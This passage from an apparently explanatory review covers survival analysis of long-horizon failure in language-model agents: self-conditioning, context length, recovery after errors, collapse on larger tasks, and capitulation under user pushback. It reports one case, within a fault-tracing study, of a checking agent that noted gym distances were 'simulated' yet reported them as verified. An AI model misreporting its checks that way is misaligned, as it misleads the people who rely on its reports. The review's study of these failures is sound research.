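With all the data, the best estimate of k was 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. But in the newer release, the sign of rising risk disappears when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR timed people, or only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the typical estimates also moved closer to a constant hazard. Combining two kinds of task with different success curves could create a false sign of rising risk, and errors in the human times could hide a real one. Zhao could not tell which explanation was right.

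Runs of the same task also have to be independent of each other. If a faulty server caused several runs that started together to fail, their agreement would look like evidence of rising risk. In one of Zhao's worked examples, a correlation of only 0.1 between runs raises the estimate of k from its true value of 2 to 2.7. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, which started at least an hour apart. This removes the effect of problems confined to one batch, but not of problems that persisted from one batch to the next.

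The other conditions are harder to check. The success curve has to be log-logistic, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Even if both hold, k describes what happens within a run only under the prefix assumption, which failed in Zhao's experiments. If longer software tasks are also harder from the start, METR's data could give a k above 1 even if an agent's risk is constant during each run.

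### Tests that record progress partway through

Zhao's experiments suggest that benchmarks that already repeat their runs could be improved with little extra work. Designers could create tasks of different lengths with matching openings, choose one or more checkpoints in advance, and record whether each run was still correct there. The most direct test is to run the same task at two lengths, but this isn't essential. When Zhao used a random half of the instances for the short version and the other half for the long one, the difference was still statistically significant in all 200 random splits of one experiment's data and in 76% of the splits of another's.

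Designers should also be careful about removing tasks that every model passes or every model fails, because these tasks help show how much difficulty varies. In simulations based on METR's data, removing them made estimates of k too low, which favours the view that risk falls as a task goes on.

### What the declining-risk view can still claim

The success curve is still useful for predicting an agent's success on a task of a given length, whether it comes from changing risk or from a mixture. Someone who picks a ten-hour task at random only needs the average success rate on such tasks. Ord's conclusion that agents do better on very long tasks than a half-life predicts, and worse on very short ones, therefore doesn't depend on what happens within a run.

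However, the curve depends on the tasks as well as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time may not relate to difficulty in the same way for newly built, longer tasks. The curve's shape could therefore change as METR adds tasks, even if agents keep failing in the same way.

Early success also predicts a lower risk of later failure, even if risk is constant within every task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, a run that has lasted 30 minutes is probably on an easy task, so its hazard is 1.6% per minute, compared with 5.5% for a new run on an unknown task.

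The reason for the low risk matters when deciding whether to restart. If the risk is low because the task is easy, restarting the same task would keep it at about 1.6% per minute but lose the work already done. If risk instead falls as an agent gets further into a task, restarting would bring back the higher risk of the early minutes.

Risk may still fall within some agents' runs. Hamilton's curves are compatible with a k between 0.6 and 1, and the evidence from repeated runs depends too heavily on its assumptions to rule out those values. To show that risk does fall, researchers would need to take measurements during the runs.

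The comparison with people has the same weakness. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, a fitted k of 0.37 for the human professionals means that their within-task k is at least 0.37. It doesn't show that a person's risk falls faster than an agent's.

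## Whether length or earlier mistakes raise the error rate

On Zhao's task, risk rose during runs without mistakes, so earlier mistakes cannot have caused the increase. In most runs, though, the context gets longer as mistakes accumulate, so researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed to separate their effects.

### Rewriting a model's earlier answers

Sinha and colleagues used a running-sum task. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the model should reply 88 and then 57.

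The main tests used seven open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models almost never went wrong when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the errors came from having to keep a running total while doing both.

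A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. The score still fell as runs went on, which means the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying earlier ones forward.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Frailty can't explain this further drop, because the errors were planted and the runs with more of them were not harder to begin with. The drop is therefore evidence for self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely.

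The loss of accuracy with an error-free history shrank in larger models, and almost disappeared in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters. But planted errors still made these three models less accurate. One possible reason is that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern is in their context, including a pattern of mistakes.

However, an error-free history does not test length alone. By turn 100 it contains 99 earlier totals, and only the latest is useful, so the model has more old numbers to confuse with the right one as well as more text.

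Sinha and colleagues also tried to reduce self-conditioning. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B, and shorter windows helped more. Dropping older turns works on a running sum because the last total is the only past information the task requires. When asked to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 with thinking turned on sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

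### Models that reason before answering

Earlier mistakes did not raise the error rate of thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. When Gemma 3 was merely asked to write out its steps, it still made more mistakes after a history of wrong answers.

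Later work found that earlier mistakes can still affect thinking models. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), reasoning models that had a failed attempt at a problem in their context tended to make similar errors in their next attempt. The effect was strongest in smaller open-weight models and weaker in frontier models. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the new solutions resembled the wrong ones in structure, and labelling the old attempt as incorrect did not eliminate the resemblance. Thinking may have protected the models in Sinha's study because they saw only wrong totals from earlier turns, whereas these models saw a failed attempt at the same problem they were solving.

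Much of the drop in performance in such tests comes from models copying earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five. When seven open-weight models answered a multiple-choice science question incorrectly, they chose a wrong answer already in their context more than 75% of the time. In the running-sum task, the correct total usually changes at every turn, so models have no such answer to copy, and self-conditioning there must involve something other than copying.

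*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared the effect of a model's own mistakes with that of a similar amount of other text. Having its own failed program in context lowered a small code model's success rate by 6.1 percentage points, while two correct programs for other tasks had no effect, so length can't explain the drop. But a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well with its failed program in context as without it.

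### Why an earlier mistake cannot cause the first one

Self-conditioning requires a mistake in the context, so it cannot raise the first-error hazard. The error rate at step t, counting all runs, is

E_t = C_t × h_t + (1 − C_t) × e_t

Here C_t is the share of runs with no mistake before step t, h_t is the chance that such a run has its first mistake at step t, and e_t is the error rate at step t in runs that already contain a mistake. Self-conditioning, where a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, raises only e_t, so it doesn't affect the chance of finishing a task without a mistake.

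This applies to Sinha and colleagues' own results. Qwen3-32B made a mistake in half its runs by turn 15, so its first-error hazard must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn. Eliminating self-conditioning would not change that figure, because self-conditioning starts only after a first error. It would help where a run can still succeed after an error, or where each answer counts separately, as in a chat with a customer.

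The argument assumes that the scoring catches every mistake. But an agent may misread its instructions at step 3 and do nothing that is scored as an error until step 30, so its history contains a mistake long before the first recorded error. The models that Laban and colleagues tested, for example, made wrong assumptions early and failed later.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to the first-error hazard on stronger models (GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each task repeated one operation many times, such as moving each letter in a string one place along the alphabet, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high on short problems and then fell faster than it would have if the risk of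 error were constant. The length at which half the answers were right ranged from 7 to 344 items.

They describe the fall with the formula

accuracy = exp(−β × N × α^(N − 1))

where N is the number of items, β is the error rate on very short problems and α says how quickly that rate grows with length. If α is 1, the risk per item is constant. With β at 0.0001 and α at 1.05, a model gets 94.7% of 50-item problems right but only 28.6% of 100-item problems. A constant risk that matched the first figure would give 89.7% for the second. Other curves fitted as well or better, and a Weibull curve was the best of four on 14 of the 19 combinations.

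Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate at later ones. Their scores can't establish this, because a model may be more likely to get the same items wrong in a longer problem, as Zhao found. Earlier mistakes may still have contributed, because each reply contained ten problems, so a mistake in one was in the context for those after it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate at multiplying long strings of symbols from quantum physics when each problem was split across several prompts. With one prompt, it got half the answers right when the strings were about 80 symbols long. That length rose to 136 with two prompts and 155 with three. If the risk per symbol were constant, splitting the problems would have made no difference.

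### A constant hazard and falling accuracy in the same data

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft, reported signs of both constant and rising risk. Mittal analysed 10,664 runs by nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The four tasks were updating account balances, tracking a variable among distractions, making a series of edits to a string, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain one link at a time.

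The exponential curve that constant risk predicts usually fitted best. But average step accuracy on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal takes as evidence that the risk of failure rises during a run.

The two findings are compatible. If models rarely recover, as Mittal reports, success depends mainly on the first-error hazard, while step accuracy reflects the error rate across all steps. Suppose that 38% of runs are wrong from the start, that a constant hazard leaves 66% of the rest correct at the end, and that no run recovers. Average step accuracy then falls from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, as Mittal observed, even though the hazard never rises. Self-conditioning isn't needed to explain the decline either, if a wrong balance counts as a mistake at every later step. But the data would also fit a real rise in the error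 rate after the first mistake.

The exponential curve is also weak evidence of constant risk, because it was compared with only a straight line and a threshold curve. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at 16. At a constant risk per step that matched the eight-step result, it would have succeeded 76% of the time at 16 steps.

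Mittal's projections for longer tasks also need care. The average reliability per step was 0.61, which would give a 2% chance of completing eight steps if it applied to every step, but the paper projects 42%. Averaging over models and tasks with very different reliability could produce the higher figure, though a single reliability figure couldn't then describe all of them.

Mittal ran three of the tasks in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. The models received one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all the instructions in a single turn. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. When all the instructions came in one turn, each doubling cut the odds by 33%, which could not be distinguished from the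 full-history result.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. However, shortening the history also removed the models' own work, so they may have failed because they lacked information. Sinha and colleagues' short window did not have this problem. Losing earlier work can severely reduce performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), gpt-oss-120b had to calculate a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last. It was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, but another 71 runs produced none. When the software dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the context, runs failed within 12 to 24 calls.

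*ProgramDistill* (2026) provides better evidence on the number of steps. It tested nine models on programming tasks that needed a chain of dependent repairs. Success fell from 83.4% at a depth of one repair to 23.1% at a depth of eight, and it fell even among runs with contexts of similar length. If the risk per repair were constant, success at a depth of eight would be 0.834^8, or 23.4%. The models probably differed in reliability, which would make the predicted average somewhat higher. The risk per repair may therefore have risen a little, but the extra repairs alone can explain most of the fall.

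### The same problem in a longer context

Researchers can also add irrelevant text to a problem without changing the problem itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information in a problem and the question about it. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, so it could find the information, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

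Du and colleagues replaced the essays used as padding with blank spaces, because essays might distract a model. They then tried masking, which stops the model from attending to the padding but keeps the same distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell by 19.6 points on arithmetic problems and 21.1 on general knowledge. Mistral 7B's scores fell by 15.1 and 11.8 points.

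Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 tokens of spaces added, GPT-4o's score fell 7 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on programming and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0's rose 6.2 points on arithmetic. The figures for Claude are unreliable because the paper gives identical results for two unrelated tasks.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is not a fair test of length because it creates position gaps that models never encounter in training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked the model for the code. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with about 32,000 tokens of padding.

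| Padding | Share of codes recalled |
|---|---|
| Random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence | 96–99% |
| The same padding, masked | 48–54% |
| Other statements about secret codes | 11–21% (at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Neutral text barely reduced recall, but similar statements reduced it a great deal, especially those that gave a different code for the same word. In shorter contexts, five small models recalled 97–100% of codes when there was no such conflict and 25–52% when there was at least one. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that the loss from irrelevant text depended on what the text contained and stopped growing after about 50 tokens.

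Blank spaces can also lower accuracy much more than neutral text of the same length. In Liu's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36% with the same amount of blank space. Some of the loss that Du and colleagues found may therefore come from unusual padding. But Liu did not test longer neutral text on these questions, and length may still harm reasoning even if it doesn't harm recall.

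A wrong total in a model's history resembles Liu's conflicting codes because it competes with the right total. This competition could partly explain self-conditioning, though Liu's experiments did not include models' own mistakes.

### A long run in which only some abilities decline

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tracked several kinds of mistake within the same 400-step runs. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received one record at a time. It had to number each record, copy its code and add two integers, or say whether the code had appeared before.

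In 20 runs, the model never misnumbered a record, and its error rates for copying and adding changed little. Its hazard for misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, partly because the task got harder. Some later codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which is impossible near the start, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. Among codes that had appeared only 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model failed to recognize 7 of 120 in the first half of the runs and 4 of 100 in the second.

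Serval also looked only at steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind. The error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and runs on a second computer gave a similar result. The error counts are small, but self-conditioning can't explain this rise.

Serval then put unrelated prose before each new record, but didn't keep that prose in the history. This made the context only about 14% longer at step 100, yet the numbering went wrong at some point in all 20 runs. The contexts in runs without added text eventually grew longer than that with no numbering mistakes, so total length was not the cause. Serval tried four kinds of added text, and each disrupted the numbering unless it came with a reminder of the correct number.

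In another test, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's own replies at about step 100. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number until they ended at step 200. Serval's scoring counts the later steps, about 100 in each run, as errors, but Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count them as correct because each number is one more than the last. The two studies' error rates therefore can't be compared directly.

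### Which causes have support, and on which models

The experiments support several causes, but mostly on different models.

| Possible cause of more errors | Evidence | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier mistakes, when it answers directly | Strong, from rewritten histories | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| The same, when it reasons first | None on the running sum, but failed attempts at the same problem do harm | Qwen3; reasoning models up to early 2026 |
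| Text that competes with the right information | Strong for recall | Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Neutral text | Little or no effect on recall, unclear for reasoning | The same small models |
| A longer task, before any mistake | Strong on repetitive tasks | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b |

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still became less accurate as contexts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. In *LEAPS* (2026), models' recall held fairly steady from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they got worse at tracking changing information. Those tests do not separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

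The evidence on self-conditioning in real agent work is also weaker. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it keeps meeting the same obstacle, and nobody altered the histories of those runs to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

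An agent's mistake can also change the environment outside its context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers demonstrated self-conditioning using rewritten histories and no environment. If an agent has broken a file, deleting the record of the mistake leaves the file broken, and the agent may no longer know to repair it.

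## Whether agents recover after a mistake

Early mistakes matter less when they can be undone, as the example of clean and polluted conversations showed. Suppose that 3% of an agent's steps contain a mistake that will ruin the task unless repaired. Over 30 steps, the agent has a 40% chance of success if it repairs none of these mistakes, 76% if it repairs seven in ten and 91% if it repairs nine in ten. The first serious mistake usually decides the outcome if the agent rarely repairs its mistakes, but its effect soon fades if repair is reliable.

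### Evidence that agents ignored

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own account and then waited 81 turns for a reply, also traced the faults in 95 other failed runs. Most of these runs came from teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

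Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the fault. A new plan typically changed the next action but left the agent's false belief in place, so the same problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Resetting the agent's memory also would not undo changes made outside it, such as the renamed account.

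However, the study found no successful repairs largely because it included only failed runs and recorded only the faults that led to those failures. An agent that repaired 99% of its mistakes would still have a repair rate of zero in such a sample. These agents did repair some mistakes. In 11 runs, the study placed the fault later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because the agent had corrected the marked mistake and a different one then caused the failure.

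The annotator was also a model, Claude. In the 88 runs where a person had labeled the fault, Claude placed it within one step of the human label 59% of the time, but people did not check its other judgments. Some runs had little chance of recovery for reasons unrelated to the agents. In one part of the source collection, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs.

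### Mistakes in successful runs

A fairer test of recovery includes runs that succeeded. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked and finalised them.

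In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one mistake and recovered. The median recovery took five steps. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible sign of error, such as an error message (74% and 72%). But agents acted on at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Ignoring such signs is therefore typical of failed runs, but not of agents' work in general.

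The difference between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates how much paying attention helps. For failed runs, the count stops at the point after which the agent never recovered, and half of them reached that point within one step after the decisive mistake. Successful runs have no such point, so those agents had the whole run to respond. Many failing agents also kept trying after that point, and spent 39% of their remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem.

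About 433 of the successful runs contained a mistake, and the annotators identified a decisive error in all 1,184 failed runs. So roughly 27% of the runs with a mistake still succeeded.

### Why recovery depends on the task

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar rate across 2,518 runs by models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time, but the rate differed greatly between software repair and the Terminal-Bench tasks, which the study classes as computer use.

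| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When an agent repairs software, tests reveal its mistakes and confirm its fixes. The agent doesn't have to understand what went wrong. In 76% of the software runs, the agent's reasoning overlooked the first mistake. If that figure covers the same runs as the 72% success rate, at least 48% of the runs succeeded even though the agent never acknowledged its first mistake. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered much.

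The Terminal-Bench tasks may also be harder, which would lower the recovery rate regardless of the feedback. Zhao, Li and colleagues found visible signs of error in nearly three-quarters of Terminal-Bench runs, so agents there often had warnings, though a warning is less useful than a test that confirms the repair. Giving the same agents the same tasks with and without tests would show how much of the difference in recovery comes from feedback rather than task difficulty.

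Rahman and colleagues say their recovery figures indicate only a general direction because the samples are small. The figures also leave out the roughly 43% of failed runs in which the failure built up gradually and annotators found no single turning point. Neither this study nor the Terminal-Bench one tested the leading models of late 2026, which may recover more often.

### Short bursts of errors and lasting damage

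The table's last two rows suggest that mistakes come in bursts. If the risk of a mistake depended only on the previous step, an average burst would last 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, and the raised risk of another mistake would disappear within a few steps. But four out of five computer-use runs with a mistake ended in failure.

Both can be true because the annotators marked a step wrong only if it was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time. An agent that corrupts a database and then writes a report from it may make no further wrong decisions, but the report will still be wrong. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A mistake can decide the outcome without making the agent more likely to err again, so counting only new errors will underestimate how much history matters.

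Frailty could also produce these bursts. Suppose one run in 20 is so difficult that the agent gets 60% of its steps wrong, the agent gets 2% wrong in all other runs, and no step affects any other. The agent would then get a step wrong 3.2% of the time after a correct step and 37.5% of the time after a wrong one, close to the figures for software engineering.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Lee (2026) dealt with this objection in *Capable but Unreliable* by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The runs came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday software such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. Each of 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, attempted each task three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in one or two of the three runs.

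For each task, Lee identified the usual tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. The score for how closely a run kept to this usual path is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

where T is the set of tools the run used and C is the usual set. A run that used all three usual tools and one other would score 3/4. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score.

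Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap, because each comparison is between runs of the same task.

Lee also studied off-path calls, which are calls to tools outside the usual set. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. This estimate compares calls only within the same run, so runs that were off-path throughout don't distort it, as they could distort the pooled comparison of wrong steps.

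However, one off-path call may not cause the next. An agent reading several web pages may call the same unusual tool repeatedly because that stage of its work requires it. Off-path calls are also not necessarily mistakes. They clustered nearly as much in successful runs, where the increase was 20.7 points, as in failed ones, where it was 24.7.

The link between leaving the usual path and failing has similar problems. An early misunderstanding could lead the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. Lee argues that the comparison works like an experiment because the runs differ only in the randomness in how the model picks its tokens. But that randomness affects everything in the run, and Lee acknowledges that an unobserved cause of this kind is possible.

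Failure can also lower the score. In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone, a kind of project deadline, on GitHub. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page in a different format and made 32 more off-path calls without ever writing the required file. Not writing the file was part of the failure, but it also meant that the run never used one of the usual tools, which lowered its score. Across all the runs, more than half of the gap in scores appeared in the last quarter of the run, where such missing final steps would show up.

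Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs furthest from the usual path would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this without restarting any runs. The estimate also assumes that a monitor could check each run three-quarters of the way through, but a run's final length is unknown while the agent is still working. Restarting some runs at random and letting others continue would test the estimate directly.

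### When failing runs begin to look different

Lee found no clear difference between the first halves of successful and failed runs. This seems to conflict with the studies that traced failures to early mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues, for example, placed the decisive mistake at a median of step 7 in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps.

The two results are compatible if early mistakes are often hard to see. In one Terminal-Bench run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong directory. The first visible error came at step 23, when a command reported that the directory was not a repository. Until then, a list of the tools the agent had used would have looked normal.

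Hindsight may also make decisive mistakes seem earlier than they were. Annotators who know that a run failed can look back for a cause, but they would count a similar mistake in a successful run as one the agent recovered from. When Zhao, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run, it detected at most 28.8% of the runs that were already past recovery, and the median detection came no earlier than the point of no return.

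Some earlier reports of successful early warning may mostly reflect task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solved one software task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that rates every run of the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This predictor uses no information about what the agent does, and on either task alone its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

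The same thing happened in 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945. A predictor given the first five turns scored 0.686 across all tasks, but only 0.543 when comparing runs of the same model on the same task. That second score rose to 0.653 after 20 turns, so signs of failure did emerge as the runs continued, though the comparison no longer included runs that had ended early. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed close to 0.5 for all 20 turns.

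These results mean that a high score across many tasks is poor evidence that an individual run has started to go wrong. They don't show that early mistakes are harmless, because a predictor would also score 0.5 if it couldn't detect the mistakes, or if agents repaired them equally often in failed and successful runs, and the failed runs failed for some later reason.

### Sudden collapse on larger tasks

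In some experiments, agents succeed almost every time until a task reaches a certain size, then almost always fail. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, compare this to water boiling. In their main test, models had to move objects between rooms and containers, and a puzzle's size measured how many rooms, containers and objects the model had to track. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle of size 5 and none of size 20 or more. The drop was centred on a size of about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 19 for GPT-4o-mini and about 10 for Llama 3 70B.

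If each thing to track carried the same risk, success would not fall so steeply. Even if the true success rate at size 5 were only 97%, the rate at size 20 would still be 0.97^4, or 89%. But this compares puzzles of different sizes, and a larger puzzle could be riskier from the first step.

Song and Cai also had the agent write down what it believed about the puzzle at each step, and compared this record with the truth. In failed runs near the puzzle size at which success collapsed, the record usually became unreliable before the agent first attempted something impossible, with a median lead of two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the record was 84% accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 39% accurate at that action. So a false belief often came before the first visible mistake, as in the run in which the agent built a website in the wrong place.

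The agents had little chance to recover. One part of the system checked every planned action for errors, but its warnings could not change the action or correct the record. The experiment therefore shows how this design fails. An agent that could act on its own warnings might do better.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found sharp drops in success on a wider range of tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using a benchmark called HORIZON that lengthens tasks by adding subtasks. In most of these settings, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell slowly at first and then abruptly. The abrupt drop came after only a few subtasks on websites and later on operating systems and databases.

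A constant risk per subtask would cause the largest drop in success at the start, so a slow decline followed by a collapse suggests that the risk was higher in longer tasks. But longer tasks may again have been harder from the beginning. In the study, a model read each failed run and labelled it using seven causes of failure, including "history error accumulation". In one database example, an agent forgot to exclude deleted records from an early table and then used that table in all its later analyses. Correcting the table would have prevented the later errors, but labelling failed runs cannot show how often other agents make the same mistake and fix it.

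## Whether consistency and persona weaken as a conversation lengthens

Failure can be harder to define in a conversation than in a long agent task, which usually has a definite result. A chatbot may drop a correct answer because the user objects, or gradually stop behaving like the assistant its developers trained. Two studies measured, turn by turn, how long models stick to an answer or a decision, and others have tracked how well models keep to an instruction or a character.

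### Dropping a correct answer under pressure

Li and colleagues asked nine models 700 questions on 39 subjects and followed correct answers with up to eight messages of pushback, collecting 36,951 turns. They then looked for features of a conversation that predict how soon the model will give its first wrong answer.

The main features measure drift, which here means change in the user's messages, not in the model's behaviour. A separate program turns each message into a vector, and the drift between two messages is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 for messages with the same meaning and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Prompt-to-prompt drift compares the user's latest message with the one before it, and cumulative drift is the sum of these changes since the start of the conversation. The other features include the subject, the difficulty of the question and which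 model is answering.

The study used three kinds of survival model. A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each feature:

h(t) = h_0(t) × exp(β_1 × x_1 + β_2 × x_2 + …)

The baseline h_0(t) can rise or fall from turn to turn, but a one-unit increase in a feature x multiplies it by the same factor, the hazard ratio exp(β), at every turn. In an accelerated failure time model, features instead stretch or shrink the time to failure. With a factor of 0.5, conversations reach any given share of failures in half as many turns. A random survival forest uses many decision trees to sort conversations into groups with similar features, then averages the risk in the matching groups.

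The best accelerated failure time models correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail first 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the basic Cox model and 84.5% for the forest. Much of this accuracy may come from information about which model is answering and how hard the question is. Failure predictors for agents had the same weakness. They looked accurate across many tasks but could barely distinguish between two runs of the same task.

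Sharp changes from one user message to the next were the strongest predictor of failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But the messages came from eight templates, so the size of the change mostly reflects which challenge followed which. A particularly persuasive challenge could cause the failure, whether or not it differed sharply from the previous message.

In the accelerated failure time model, higher cumulative drift went with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as a conversation moves along. A simpler explanation is that cumulative drift can only grow, so conversations that last longer have more of it. If each message after the first adds 0.5, a conversation that fails at turn 3 has a total of 1, and one that lasts all eight turns has 3.5, even if drift has no effect on failure.

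The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, and its estimated hazard was also lower where cumulative drift was high. But frailty could explain that. If sharp changes are dangerous, the conversations that have survived many of them are mostly about questions on which the AI model's answers are hard to change. Their risk would be low even if the AI model had not adapted. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed much sooner than the rest.

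The study used one of its models as a warning system that raised an alert when the predicted chance of failure within two turns was high enough. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before 76% of the 88 failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 19% of the 52 conversations that did not fail. A simpler system based only on drift caught 62% of the failures and raised false alarms in 32% of the other conversations.

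These results may overstate how well the models forecast. One of the accelerated failure time models had a prediction error of exactly zero at turn 8, which is implausible for a real forecast. Totals calculated over a whole conversation reveal how long it lasted, so the models' inputs may have included information that a live system would lack.

### What a violated assumption means

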